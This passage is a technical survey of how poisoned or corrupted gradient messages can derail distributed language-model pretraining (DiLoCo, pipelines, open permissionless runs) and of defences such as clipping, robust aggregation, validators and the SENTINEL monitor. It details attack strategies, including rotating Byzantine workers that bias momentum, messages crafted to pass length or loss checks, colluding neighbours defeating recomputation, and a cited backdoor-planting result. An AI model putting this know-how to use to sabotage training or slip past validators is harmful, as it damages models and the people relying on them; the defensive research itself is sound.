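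A poisoned update can also push $x$ so far that the run settles in neither basin. At $x=-100$ the curvature is about 31,000, so with a learning rate of 0.01 the next honest step overshoots so far that the run diverges.

Ending up in a different basin does not necessarily make a real network worse. Altenbernd and colleagues compared faulty runs with otherwise identical fault-free runs. The faulty runs with a higher loss had relatively large parameter differences, but so did some whose loss was not higher. They suggest that the effect on loss depends on which parameters change.

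### Landing where there is no slope

When attention saturates, its gradient can nearly vanish. Suppose a token divides its attention between two others whose scores differ by $z$. The favoured token gets the weight $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the slope of that weight with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$. At $z=0.2$ the slope is about 0.25, but at $z=20$ it is $2\times10^{-9}$. Plain SGD would need an impractically large number of steps to undo such a gap. Adam works better because it scales up small gradients, until they are so small that the constant $\epsilon$ dominates the denominator of its update.

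The saturation lasts only if the corruption is in the weights. Attention scores are products of two sets of vectors, queries and keys, which the model computes with separate weight matrices. If a poisoned update makes both matrices ten times larger, every score becomes 100 times larger, and a gap of 0.2 between two scores becomes 20. A hardware fault in the score computation is less dangerous because the weights stay intact and the next forward pass recomputes the scores.

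A poisoned update can stop a ReLU unit from learning. Suppose a unit computes $\max(0,\,wx+b)$, with $w=1$ and inputs $x$ between −3 and 3. If a poisoned update sets $b$ to −5, the unit outputs zero for every input. Its gradient is then also zero, so honest data can't change $w$ or $b$. Weight decay doesn't help either, because it shrinks both by the same factor and $wx+b$ stays negative. The unit works again only if earlier layers change enough to send it larger inputs. Most current language models use smoother units, whose slope for negative inputs is usually tiny rather than exactly zero.

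A large network can tolerate a few dead units. To make training collapse, a poisoned interval would have to disable a large share of the network's units, or a layer that all signals pass through.

### Damage outside the parameters

A poisoned step can stop training, regardless of where it moves the model's parameters, by damaging Adam's second moment or turning a parameter into NaN. A finite spike in the second moment only slows updates to the affected parameter. An infinite second moment or a NaN parameter is permanent, so these are the clearest cases of one step ruining a run.

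An attack that only zeroes the gradient can also leave Adam unstable when it ends. As described earlier, a worker can do this by making the gradient norm infinite, which causes clipping to zero the whole gradient. After 100 such steps with $\beta_2=0.95$, the second moment shrinks to 0.6% of its value. The first honest gradient restores part of it, but the rescaled curvature at that step is still about four times its usual level. This could start a spike in a run already near its stability limit. The danger is brief, because the second moment returns to half its normal value within about 14 honest steps.

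### How far a few steps can go

Under plain gradient descent with clipping, no step is longer than the learning rate times the clipping limit $\tau$. An interval of $k$ poisoned steps can therefore move the model by at most

$$k\,\eta\,\tau.$$

This bound holds however large the numbers the workers send are. To move the model farther, an attacker has to poison more steps. In the two-basin example, with a learning rate of 0.01, pushing the model from 3 over the ridge at 1 takes more than 200 poisoned steps with a clipping limit of 1, but can take only one without clipping.

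The damage can grow faster than the distance. On a quadratic, a model pushed from its minimum by $k\eta\tau$ has an excess loss of $h(k\eta\tau)^2/2$. If the push is in the sharpest direction that is still stable, where $h=2/\eta$, this comes to

$$k^2\,\eta\,\tau^2.$$

With a learning rate of 0.001 and a clipping limit of 1, the excess is 0.001 after one step, 0.1 after ten steps and 10 after a hundred.

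The bound doesn't apply to Adam, which rescales the gradient after clipping. An Adam step that changes each of 60 million parameters by one learning rate of 0.001 moves the model a distance of 7.7, compared with at most 0.001 for clipped gradient descent. Adam's steps are also limited, to 10 learning rates per parameter with the default settings, so the length of the poisoned interval matters for Adam too. Adam's momentum also keeps moving the parameters after the interval ends.

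The effects of repeated poisoned intervals add up only if the next interval arrives before the model has recovered from the last, so a fault that is harmless in sharp directions can slowly do damage in flat ones. Suppose a fault pushes the quadratic's parameter by the same distance every 100 steps. In a sharp direction with $\eta h=0.1$, almost nothing remains of one push when the next arrives. In a flat direction with $\eta h=0.001$, 90% remains, and the pushes accumulate to about ten times the size of one.

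### Early, middle and late in a run

Most runs raise the learning rate during warm-up, then lower it gradually. Early in warm-up, a poisoned step moves the parameters little because the learning rate is small, but the loss may be sharply curved then. According to *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (2024), Adam's rescaled sharpness can be so large at the start that training without warm-up produces large catapults (sudden spikes in the loss) and sometimes fails. A poisoned interval that moves the model into a sharper region during warm-up can cause the same instability later, when the learning rate peaks.

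When the learning rate peaks, poisoned steps are longest and the stability limit is lowest. Honest steps are also longest then, so the model recovers fastest, provided it is still in a region where it can recover.

Late in the run, the poison moves the model less, but less training remains to repair it. For clipped gradient descent on a quadratic, this trade-off has an exact worst point. Suppose the learning rate falls in a straight line to zero, reaching $\eta=cT$ when $T$ steps are left. A poisoned step at that moment moves the parameter by up to $cT\tau$, and the remaining honest steps reduce this to about

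$$cT\tau\,e^{-hcT^2/2},$$

which is largest at $T=1/\sqrt{hc}$. If the rate falls from 0.1 to zero over 10,000 steps and the curvature is 0.1, the worst moment is 1,000 steps before the end. By then the learning rate is a tenth of its peak, and 61% of the displacement survives. In flatter directions the worst moment comes earlier.

One real run suggests that a model may learn little at the very end of training. *K2-V2* reports that during pretraining of its 70-billion-parameter model, the training loss and the length of the parameter vector stagnated once the learning rate fell below 1% of its peak. The team then held the rate at 1% for the rest of that phase. So late in training, the run could easily end before a parameter with an inflated second moment returned to its normal speed.

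### What happened when researchers varied rate and duration

Altenbernd and colleagues measured how the frequency and length of a fault affect training. They trained the 60-million-parameter model for 1,000 steps with clipping on and ten random seeds, and flipped a high exponent bit in what was probably the last backward routine. Without faults, the loss was 4.30 and varied by 0.006 between seeds. The last column divides the extra loss by the expected number of faulty steps.

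| Faulty steps | Expected number | Evaluation loss | Extra loss per faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 1,000 | 7.38 | 0.003 |
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 4.77 | 0.005 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 4.33 | 0.003 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 4.30 | Too small to measure |

Altenbernd and colleagues attribute the large drop between the first two rows to recovery, which requires clean steps between faults. But the extra loss per faulty step is about the same in the first three rows. This looks more like accumulating damage than a threshold beyond which training breaks.

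To test duration, they started a fault at step 500 and kept it active for up to nine consecutive steps.

| Consecutive faulty steps | Evaluation loss at step 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.30 |
| 3 | 4.31 |
| 5 | 4.32 |
| 7 | 4.33 |
| 9 | 4.35 |

Longer faults caused higher bumps in the loss and longer recoveries. Nine faulty steps in a row raised the loss by 0.05, compared with 0.03 for about ten scattered ones. Momentum and repeated pushes reinforcing each other could explain the difference, but it may be chance, because the loss with scattered faults varied by 0.018 between seeds.

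The nine steps' effect on the loss, 0.05, is equivalent to at most about 120 steps of lost training, because the clean model's loss fell from 4.30 to 3.88 over the next 1,000 steps. In the longer runs of 10,000 steps, where a fault lasting one to five steps occurred about once every 100 steps, the final loss matched that of a clean run 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier. Altenbernd and colleagues estimate that each fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps on average.

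These results suggest that a single corrupted step doesn't always ruin a run. With clipping on, one step of quite severe corruption had no measurable effect on the loss, but the same fault without clipping froze training permanently. The rate and duration tests also took place entirely within warm-up, so the learning rate was at half its peak when the longer faults began. The model was small and still improving quickly, which gave it plenty of opportunity to recover. An attacker might also deliberately push the model towards a ridge or a sharp region, which a bit flip would do only by chance.

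### Rounds in which attackers hold the majority

Robust aggregation protects a run only in rounds where most of the contributing workers are honest. In projects with many participants, the server often picks a few workers at random for each round, so attackers who are a minority overall can be a majority in some rounds. If 20 of 100 workers are Byzantine and the server picks five, attackers hold at least three of the five places in about 5% of rounds, or about 53 rounds in a run of 1,000. *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues, 2023) points out that a single such round can destroy the whole run.

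Their solution limits how much any one round can change the server's estimate of the gradient. In most rounds, worker $i$ computes its gradient on the same data at the new parameters and at the old ones, and sends the difference $\Delta_i$. The server clips each difference and adds the robust combination to its previous estimate:

$$g_{k+1}=g_k+\text{RobustRule}\big(\text{clip}_{\tau_k}(\Delta_i)\big),\qquad \tau_k=\alpha\,\lVert\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k\rVert.$$

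The clipping limit $\tau_k$ is $\alpha$ times the length of the last step. This works because of smoothness, the assumption that the gradient changes by at most a constant $\mathcal L$ times the distance the parameters move. If $\alpha$ is at least $\mathcal L$, clipping leaves honest differences unchanged. It holds attackers to the same limit even if they fill every place in the round.

Since the last step was $\eta$ times $g_k$, the limit equals $\alpha\eta$ times the length of $g_k$. Suppose $\alpha\eta=0.1$ and the robust rule never outputs a vector longer than its longest input. One majority round can then change the estimate by at most 10% of its length, which turns it by less than 6 degrees. Attackers would need at least 16 majority rounds in a row to turn it by a right angle. In the 5% example, such a streak would practically never happen by chance.

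The error stays in the estimate because later rounds add their differences to it. To clear it, the server occasionally collects full gradients and builds a new estimate from those alone. The server doesn't clip these messages, so attackers must not hold a majority in such a round. The method therefore lets the server pick a larger group of workers for these rounds. With 20 attackers among 100 workers, any group of 41 or more has an honest majority.

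Computing a full gradient requires a pass over all of a worker's data, which is hardly feasible with the trillions of tokens that language models train on. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, a 2026 doctoral thesis by the same lead researcher, Malinovskii, includes an analysis that doesn't need these full passes. The 2023 paper also proposes adding similar clipping to other robust methods, but as a heuristic without the same proof.

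### Attackers that take turns

Worker momentum is a good defence against a fixed group of attackers because it averages away the noise that hides them. But it also carries poisoned gradients into later messages. With a decay rate of $\beta=0.99$, a worker's message is in effect an average of its last 100 gradients. If the worker adds bad gradients to that average for a while and then becomes honest, its messages remain biased long afterwards, because the bias halves only every 69 steps.

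Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024) built an attack on this weakness in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*. Only one of the three workers is Byzantine at any time, which a median should tolerate. Let $v$ be the bias the attacker wants. With $\beta=0.99$, the workers take turns being Byzantine for about 33 steps each. At the start of its turn, a worker adds roughly $49v$ to its gradient, which raises the bias in its running average to $v$. It then adds $v$ at each later step to keep the bias there. When its turn ends, the worker computes honest gradients again, but its bias falls only to $0.51v$ by its next turn 67 steps later.

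After the first cycle, all three messages are therefore biased in the same direction by between $0.51v$ and $v$ at every step. No robust rule can remove this bias, because every message carries it. The length of $v$ also has no limit. On a quadratic with two parameters, Dorfman and colleagues found that the error under this attack levelled off well above the minimum, and that a stronger attack left a larger error. When the same worker was Byzantine throughout, the strength of the attack had no such clear effect.

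Worker momentum can prolong the effect of a single poisoned interval. If a software bug corrupts most workers' gradients for one step, a server that combines gradients directly receives good messages again at the next step. With worker momentum, most messages stay slightly wrong in the same way for a few hundred steps. The total error may be no larger than without momentum, but the robust aggregation rule filters none of it out.

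DynaBRO, the method Dorfman and colleagues propose instead, reduces noise within a round and carries no gradients over to the next. In each round, the server draws a random whole number $J$, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. Every worker computes $2^J$ gradients at the same parameters. The server applies a robust rule to the workers' averages over one gradient, over half of the gradients and over all of them, which gives $\hat g^{0}$, $\hat g^{J-1}$ and $\hat g^{J}$. The update uses

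$$g=\hat g^{0}+2^{J}\big(\hat g^{J}-\hat g^{J-1}\big).$$

The factor $2^J$ cancels the probability of drawing $J$, so in the average over all possible draws, the terms cancel in pairs and leave only the result for the largest allowed batch. That batch has about as many gradients as the run has rounds. Large batches reduce the noise that can conceal an attack, yet the average computation per round grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

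Attackers gain nothing by changing places only between rounds, because the next round starts afresh. Changes within a round are harder to handle because they can make $\hat g^J$ and $\hat g^{J-1}$ differ by much more than honest noise would, and the factor $2^J$ then magnifies the difference. A fail-safe uses $\hat g^0$ alone if the difference is too large.

Dorfman and colleagues prove that over $T$ rounds the method can tolerate on the order of $\sqrt T$ rounds with such changes and still converge nearly as fast as the best methods do against fixed attackers. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100 rounds in 10,000, or 1,000 in a million, so the tolerable share falls from 1% to 0.1%. Beyond this point, the error bound rises in proportion to the number of affected rounds. The proof assumes that attackers are always a minority, that all workers draw from the same data and that gradient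 noise has a fixed maximum.

The researchers ran a test on MNIST with 17 workers, choosing a new set of eight attackers every $K$ rounds. Worker momentum with $\beta=0.99$ failed at $K=100$, while $\beta=0.9$ still worked well at $K=20$. This fits the idea that the averaging window should be shorter than the time between switches. The new method's accuracy was stable at every switching rate.

They also trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 25 workers, each of which turned Byzantine at random and stayed so for a fixed number of steps, much as an intermittently faulty machine would. When each worker had a 1% chance per step of turning faulty and faults lasted ten steps, an average of about 9% of workers were faulty at a time, and momentum with $\beta=0.9$ did slightly better than DynaBRO. When faults lasted 50 steps, or began five times as often, the average rose to about a third, and attackers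 outnumbered honest workers in some rounds. DynaBRO did much better than momentum and plain SGD in those settings. All these runs left out DynaBRO's fail-safe, so they don't test the part of the method that handles changes within a round.

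## Is one poisoned interval worse when workers synchronise rarely?

When workers average their gradients at every step, a worker that malfunctions for 500 steps sends 500 bad messages, and the honest workers can respond after each one. In DiLoCo, the same worker sends one message containing the effect of all 500 steps. That message can do far more damage if the others apply it unchecked, but they have minutes to check it instead of a fraction of a second.

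### One round of DiLoCo

In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained language models of 60 to 400 million parameters, usually with eight workers and 500 local steps per round. The workers take these steps with AdamW, the inner optimiser. If worker $i$ starts a round with the shared parameters $\theta$ and ends with $\theta_i$, its pseudo-gradient is $\theta-\theta_i$.

The outer optimiser, which applies the workers' average to the shared model, is SGD with Nesterov momentum. In a common formulation, with $\Delta$ for the averaged pseudo-gradient, it computes

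$$b\leftarrow\mu b+\Delta,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\gamma\,(\Delta+\mu b).$$

Here $b$ is the outer momentum, a decaying sum of past averages. Douillard and colleagues set the outer learning rate $\gamma$ to 0.7 and the momentum decay $\mu$ to 0.9. Nesterov momentum gives the newest average more weight than ordinary momentum does.

Horoi and colleagues note that DiLoCo workers keep their inner optimiser's moments from one round to the next. Workers don't share these moments, so a fault that inflates one worker's second moment slows only that worker. If workers averaged gradients at every step, the corrupted gradient would enter every worker's moments.

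### What one bad message does

Suppose one of eight workers adds a corrupted part of length $K$ to its pseudo-gradient. The average then contains a corrupted part of length $K/8$, and the outer optimiser immediately moves the model by $0.7\times1.9\times K/8$, or about $0.17K$. Momentum adds another $0.07K$ in the next round, and each later round adds 0.9 times as much as the one before. The total is

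$$\frac{0.7}{1-0.9}\times\frac K8=0.875K.$$

This is seven times the $K/8$ that simple averaging of the workers' parameters would give. In *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD*, Khaled, Kale and colleagues (2025) describe $\gamma/(1-\mu)$ as the effective outer learning rate. Their theorem covers ordinary momentum on convex (bowl-shaped) losses, but Nesterov momentum gives the same total.

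Only about a fifth of the movement happens in the poisoned round. The model has moved $0.46K$ after five more rounds and $0.79K$ after twenty, by which time each worker has taken another 10,000 steps. Restoring the old parameters but keeping the outer momentum would still move the model by the remaining $0.71K$.

Momentum amplifies honest messages by the same factor, so it doesn't increase the corrupted message's share of the total. The total also leaves out any correction by the honest workers. If the loss curves so sharply in some direction that an honest worker can reach the minimum within one round, a displacement of less than $0.005K$ remains after four honest rounds. The displacement is near $0.88K$ only where the loss is so flat that the workers barely correct it in a round.

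The outer optimiser doesn't limit $K$. Gradient clipping and AdamW act inside each worker, before it computes the pseudo-gradient, so they can't limit changes that a malicious worker or a faulty link makes to the finished message. A NaN in one message makes the corresponding shared parameter and its outer momentum NaN.

### Errors that grow during a round

A small fault can also grow large before the worker sends anything. Suppose eight workers minimise the loss $x^2/2$ using plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.1, and one worker reverses the sign of its gradient. If the workers average at every step, the gradients from the seven honest workers easily outweigh the reversed one. If they average only at the end of the round, the faulty worker's copy of the model gets 10% farther from the minimum at every step until then. The table shows the distance from the minimum after one round from $x=1$,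 with simple averaging and no outer momentum.

| Steps in the round | Averaging at every step | Averaging once at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.0004 | 1,700 |
| 500 | 10⁻¹⁷ | 6 × 10¹⁹ |

AdamW prevents this explosion because it moves each parameter by roughly one learning rate per step, however large the gradient. After 500 steps in the wrong direction, the faulty copy is about 500 normal steps from where it started, which shifts the average by about 62 steps. If the fault continues in every round, the shared parameter settles about 71 normal steps from the minimum, where the pull of the seven honest workers cancels that of the faulty one. If the workers averaged at every step, the parameter would still reach the minimum despite the same fault.

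### Limiting each message

If the workers shorten every unusually long pseudo-gradient to a typical honest length $L$, one poisoned message can move the model by at most $0.88L$ in total. Eight identical honest messages of length $L$ would move it by $7L$. Reversing one of them cuts the total to $5.25L$, so the round loses a quarter of its effect but still moves the model in the right direction.

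Real pseudo-gradients are less aligned than that. If the seven honest ones were all at right angles to each other, their sum would be only $2.6L$ long, and the poisoned message would be more than a third of that length. An attacker can also stay within a length limit and still put the whole permitted length into a few parameters, or send a harmful message of normal length in every round.

### Fewer messages, but more time for each

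In the main experiment by Douillard and colleagues, the workers trained for 64,000 steps and sent 1,024 messages over 128 rounds. They would have sent 512,000 if they had averaged at every step. A monitor that needs 20 messages from a worker to establish a baseline would have them after 20 steps with averaging at every step, but only after 10,000 steps with DiLoCo.

However, synchronising rarely makes it practical to test each message. A validator, a machine that checks contributions, can apply each pseudo-gradient to a copy of the model and measure whether the loss on some text goes up or down. For eight workers this takes nine forward passes, including one on the unchanged model. If a forward pass takes a third as long as a training step, the test takes as long as three steps. Waiting for it at every step would quadruple the training time, but waiting once per round of 500 steps adds only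 0.6%.

Mistakenly rejecting some honest messages also seems to do little harm. Douillard and colleagues randomly dropped workers' messages, and each affected worker continued from its own parameters. Even when they dropped half the messages and the workers had different kinds of data, perplexity rose by only 2.1%, although it spiked temporarily during training. But these random losses affected all workers equally. A validator that kept rejecting a worker with unusual data would deprive the model of that data.

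### How open runs screen contributions

INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, was trained in an early large DiLoCo run over the internet, on machines from 30 independent providers whom the organisers had approved. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) report in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* that each node trained alone for about 38 minutes between synchronisations. Every node sent a "heartbeat" every two seconds, and the system removed any node that was silent for six seconds. This detects crashed machines, but a machine that computes wrong numbers can keep sending heartbeats.

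The nodes also compressed their pseudo-gradients to 8-bit numbers, clipping values more than six standard deviations from the mean of each tensor (a block of parameters). Clipping weakens a single extreme value but does not protect against a message whose values are all too large, because the standard deviation grows with them. The nodes combined their messages by ring all-reduce, so no machine had all the messages and could compare them.

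Some later runs let anyone take part. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a system that scores participants and pays them accordingly. The team used it to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds. Participants sent compressed gradient information rather than the result of many local steps.

Gauntlet's validator takes a small step along a participant's contribution and measures how much the loss drops on random data. To catch participants who copy someone else's work, it also measures the drop on data assigned to that participant, which should be larger if the participant trained on it. Quicker checks cover punctuality, data format and whether a few of the participant's parameters match the validator's. The system then scales the accepted contributions to equal length, combines them and keeps only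 the sign of each entry, so no parameter can move more than a fixed distance per round.

However, the validator could run the loss test on only five participants per round, while the system combined contributions from the 15 with the highest scores, so at least ten entered the model without a loss test in that round. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious behaviour may go undetected and that a bad contribution can get in before the sender's score drops. They say equalising the lengths greatly reduced the influence of Byzantine participants, but give no figures. Their simulations included a participant with extra data and one that had fallen three rounds behind, but no attacker.

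In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) then combined Gauntlet with DiLoCo-style rounds to train a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. Participants trained for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and uploaded their compressed pseudo-gradients to storage that the validator and all other participants could read. The validator chose up to 20 contributions per round, and the system scaled them relative to their median length.

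The outer optimiser had a learning rate of 1, later reduced to 0.65, and no momentum. With 20 contributors, a corrupted part of length $K$ would therefore move the model by at most about $K/20$, even before the scaling. The compression can spread a brief fault over several rounds, though, because each participant sends only 64 of every 4,096 values and keeps the rest, reduced by 5% per round, to add to later pseudo-gradients.

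On average, 24.4 participants submitted a contribution in each round and 16.9 had theirs included. The organisers deliberately kept more participants active than there were places, so the difference can't be read as the number of poisoned updates. Lidin and colleagues also list failed checks, low quality and suspected copying as reasons for exclusion, but they don't say how often each occurred.

The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. At least 70 participants contributed, so open participation did not prevent a good result. But the published figures do not show whether a capable attacker tried to wreck the run.

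A malicious update can also pass a loss test. Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *Ghost in the Cloud* that a single participant could plant a backdoor in a jointly trained language model without degrading its performance.

### Missing workers and wrong values

Google researchers led by Douillard, Rush, Donchev and Charles removed the need for all workers to finish together in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). Their workers, called learners, train independently and exchange the model with a central "syncer" in 24 fragments, one per step. The syncer waits for a minimum number of learners, allows a short grace period for others and then merges what it has received. The learners' copies of the model differ at any moment, so this is no longer synchronised training in the strict sense.

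The researchers simulated failures while training a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. In the harshest test, they assumed 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so one failed roughly every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for data-parallel training that could continue on only its healthy machines. Average scores on text benchmarks were almost identical, at 69.8 and 69.7.

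In these failures, chips stopped and later came back, sometimes with outdated parameters. The main experiments also included learners of different speeds, but none that sent wrong values. According to the paper, a hardware failure in one learner has no effect on the others. This holds for a learner that stops, but a learner with silent data corruption would keep sending updates on time, and the syncer would merge its values with the rest.

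Some features that help with missing learners could make wrong values more harmful. In most experiments the minimum number of learners was one, so a corrupted learner that reported alone would determine the whole merge instead of an eighth of it. The syncer also weights each learner by the square of its reported token count, divided by its number of steps. If one of eight otherwise equal learners reported ten times its true token count, through malice or a broken counter, it would get 93% of the weight.

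The merge averages the lengths and directions of the learners' updates separately, which should stop one huge update from determining the direction. But if one of eight updates were 1,000 times too long, a plain average of the lengths would still be about 126 times too large.

### No direct test of sabotage

No one appears to have published an attempt to wreck a DiLoCo-style pretraining run with corrupted pseudo-gradients. Baruch and colleagues attacked a setup in which workers train locally before sending their parameters, but only with small image classifiers. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) considers Byzantine participants who manipulate the fine-tuning of a language model. These participants train small additional modules while the original model stays frozen, so its owner can discard a ruined module and start again from the intact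 model. In pretraining, a poisoned message can change every parameter, and no one has yet measured how well a large model recovers from one such round.

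## What if the corrupted values pass between the model's layers?

In pipeline training, each worker holds only some of the model's layers and depends on other workers for its inputs. If one worker sends a corrupted value, honest workers process it correctly but still produce poisoned updates.

### Activations forward, gradients back

Suppose a pipeline has three stages, and each stage is a worker with one parameter. A stage multiplies its input by its parameter and passes the result on. All three parameters are 2, the input is 1 and the target output is 7, so the activations are 2, 4 and 8. If the loss is half the squared error, its slope with respect to the output is 8 − 7 = 1.

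In the backward pass, each stage needs the activation gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise if the stage's output went up a little. Multiplying it by the stage's input gives the gradient for the stage's parameter. Multiplying it by the parameter gives the activation gradient for the stage before. From last to first, the activation gradients are 1, 2 and 4, and all three parameter gradients are 4. For a stage $s$ with many layers, the two passes are

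$$h_s=f_s(h_{s-1};\theta_s),\qquad g_{s-1}=J_s^{\top}g_s,$$

where $h_s$ is the stage's output, $g_s$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, and $J_s$ contains the slopes of the stage's outputs with respect to its inputs.

Suppose the middle stage sends −4 instead of 4. The last stage outputs −8, the slope of the loss becomes −15, and the last stage's parameter gradient is (−4) × (−15) = 60. The last stage then sends −30 back. Even if the middle stage handles that value correctly, the first stage receives −60 and computes a parameter gradient of −60. Both honest workers now have gradients 15 times too large, and the first stage's gradient also has the wrong sign.

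A corrupted activation affects later stages through the forward pass and earlier stages through the backward pass, while a corrupted activation gradient affects only the stages before the sender.

### Why a median doesn't carry over

When several pipelines run in parallel, the workers that hold the same layers, called replicas, average their parameter gradients. A median or Krum could replace that average, but neither can be used to combine activations, because each pipeline processes different text. If one pipeline is processing a recipe and another a contract, the median of their activations does not represent either text.

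Taking the median of the parameter gradients doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a quarter of the workers at every stage are attackers, placed at random. The chance that a pipeline passes through $k$ stages without meeting an attacker is $0.75^k$, which is 56% after two stages, 42% after three and 3% after twelve. From the fourth stage on, most replicas receive corrupted activations, so most of the parameter gradients in the median are poisoned even though three-quarters of the workers are honest.

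### How honest workers come to look guilty

An error can also grow on its way through the pipeline. If each stage multiplies it by 1.3, it is about 14 times larger after ten stages. An attacker can then keep its own message within the normal range, while an honest worker farther along sends the first message that looks abnormal. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) calls this the cascading effect. Normalisation layers can instead shrink errors, as they probably did with the forward-pass faults that Altenbernd and colleagues injected.

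With fixed pipelines, a monitor that misses the attacker might at worst flag every worker in one pipeline. The risk is greater in SWARM, a system for training over the internet that sends each batch to any available worker at the next stage. Dolatabadi and colleagues warn that one undetected attacker could gradually corrupt every monitor's estimate of normal values, so that the monitors flag all the honest workers at a stage.

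### Recomputing the previous stage

In an early case study from 2023, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned existing language models, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, in a single pipeline. In a set share of the steps, an attacker controlled a randomly chosen middle stage and either flipped the sign of the activations or replaced the activation gradients with random numbers.

For a 350-million-parameter model trained on web text, clean fine-tuning gave a perplexity of 41. Random gradients and flipped activations each raised it to about 3,580 when they affected 70% of the steps, and flipping activations in half the steps raised it to about 3,560. At 30% of the steps, random gradients gave 355, but flipped activations gave 38, slightly better than no attack. Lu and colleagues suspect overfitting, because they had switched off dropout, a common safeguard against it. This makes their clean run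 a poor baseline, so the results at 30% are hard to interpret.

Their defence is to have each stage keep a copy of the previous stage's layers, recompute that stage's output and raise an alarm if the two results differ. A malicious stage might try to pass this check by misreporting its input, so each stage also sends its output directly to the stage two places along, which can compare it with the input reported by the stage in between. After an alarm, a trusted server can route the data around the suspect stages instead of restarting the step.

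*Position* (Lu, Dai and colleagues, 2024), the conference version of this work, calls the check a "100% detection strategy". Two neighbouring attackers could still defeat it, because the second could choose not to report the first. The check also takes extra GPU memory and slows training, though the slowdown isn't measured in the 2023 version. Dolatabadi and colleagues calculate that the check halves throughput, but they assume that half the workers only repeat the others' work.

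### What corrupted messages did to a larger pipeline

SENTINEL is meant to catch attackers without repeating their work. Its developers are at Pluralis Research, which has a commercial interest in the result. Pluralis' *SWARM Parallel with Asynchronous Updates* describes the company's goal, "Protocol Learning", as training over the internet with the model split among participants. Snewin and Ajanthan write in *Asynchronous Pipeline Parallelism* that for this to succeed, decentralised training must be competitive with centralised training.

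In their main experiment, Dolatabadi and colleagues simulated 128 workers training a Llama 3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. They split the model into 16 stages of one layer each, with eight workers running replicas of each stage. Training lasted 5,000 steps, with AdamW and a clipping limit of 1. Two of the eight replicas at each stage open to attack were malicious. The first 1,000 steps were free of attacks, and then the attackers became active about six at a time.

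Clean training reached a validation loss of 3.82 on C4, a collection of web text. When attackers sent zeros in place of activations and no defence was in place, the loss was 11.76. This is the loss of guessing uniformly among the 128,256 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary, since $\ln 128{,}256$ is 11.762. The model guesses uniformly because Llama's layers contain no constant offsets, so a layer that receives only zeros also outputs zeros. The last layer then gives every token the same score, and therefore the same probability.

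Random activations and activations that were all ones both gave a loss of 7.78. Neither contains any information about the text, so the later layers can learn only how common each token is overall, which would explain why two different attacks had the same result. When the activations are all zeros, the model can't represent even these overall token frequencies.

Attackers were probably still sending corrupted activations while the researchers measured these losses. Dolatabadi and colleagues got exactly the same loss, 11.761, on three different text collections. Zeros in every pipeline would produce that result, but damaged parameters almost certainly wouldn't. If the attackers were still active, the figures don't show how well the trained parameters would work on honest machines.

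Attacks on activation gradients are better evidence of damage to the model itself, because measuring the loss requires no backward pass, so the corrupted gradients can't directly distort the measurement. When attackers sent activation gradients from 100 steps earlier, the loss ended at 10.16. The model had already trained for 1,000 clean steps, so this looks like a training collapse. Sending zeros instead raised the loss only to 3.94. Zeros remove some of the earlier layers' training signal but don't push them in a wrong direction.

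### How SENTINEL's monitor works

All messages between stages pass through trusted machines called verifiers. For each stage, a verifier keeps a running average of the activations across replicas,

$$m_t=\beta m_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,\frac1d\sum_{r=1}^{d}h_t^{(r)},$$

where $d$ is the number of replicas and $h_t^{(r)}$ is the message from replica $r$ at step $t$. A second average tracks the activation gradients. The decay rate $\beta$ was 0.9 for activations and 0.8 for gradients, so the averages cover roughly the last ten and five steps.

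The verifier compares each new message with the average from the previous step in four ways:

- the mean absolute difference between their entries
- the squared distance after rescaling both to the same mean and spread
- the share of entries with opposite signs
- the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares how the values are distributed along random directions

A message is suspicious if any of these measures is abnormal. The verifier compares each value with honest values from the last 100 steps, and flags it if its distance from their median is at least $k$ times the gap between their lower and upper quartiles. If the median is 1.0, the quartiles are 0.9 and 1.1, and $k$ is 1.5, it flags any value that is 0.7 or less, or 1.3 or more. The verifier adjusts $k$ throughout training to keep false alarms near a chosen rate.

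The verifier bans a worker after five violations, but removes one violation from the worker's count after 100 clean steps in a row. It bans a worker immediately if a message is about 100 times over the threshold.

To avoid flagging honest workers, the verifier that finds a bad activation signals later verifiers to ignore anomalies in that batch. In the backward pass, the verifiers replace the batch's activation gradients with the stored average. If they flag more than half of a stage's replicas at once, they treat the anomalies as a natural change in the data or the model and drop the flags. They would therefore also drop the flags for a software bug that hit every replica of a stage.

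The monitor needs to compare messages over time. When Dolatabadi and colleagues had it compare them only with the current step's average during an attack that used old activations, it banned more than three honest workers for every attacker, and the loss ended at 6.25.

### What it caught and what it missed

The table gives results on C4 from the main experiment.

| Corrupted message | Loss without monitor | Loss with monitor | Attackers caught | Average steps to a ban |
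|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.82 | 3.82 | – | – |
| Activations: zeros | 11.76 | 3.81 | 100% | 6.5 |
| Activations: random | 7.78 | 3.83 | 100% | 6.5 |
| Activations: 100 steps old | 7.68 | 3.84 | 100% | 13 |
| Activations: all signs flipped | 4.11 | 3.82 | 100% | 6.4 |
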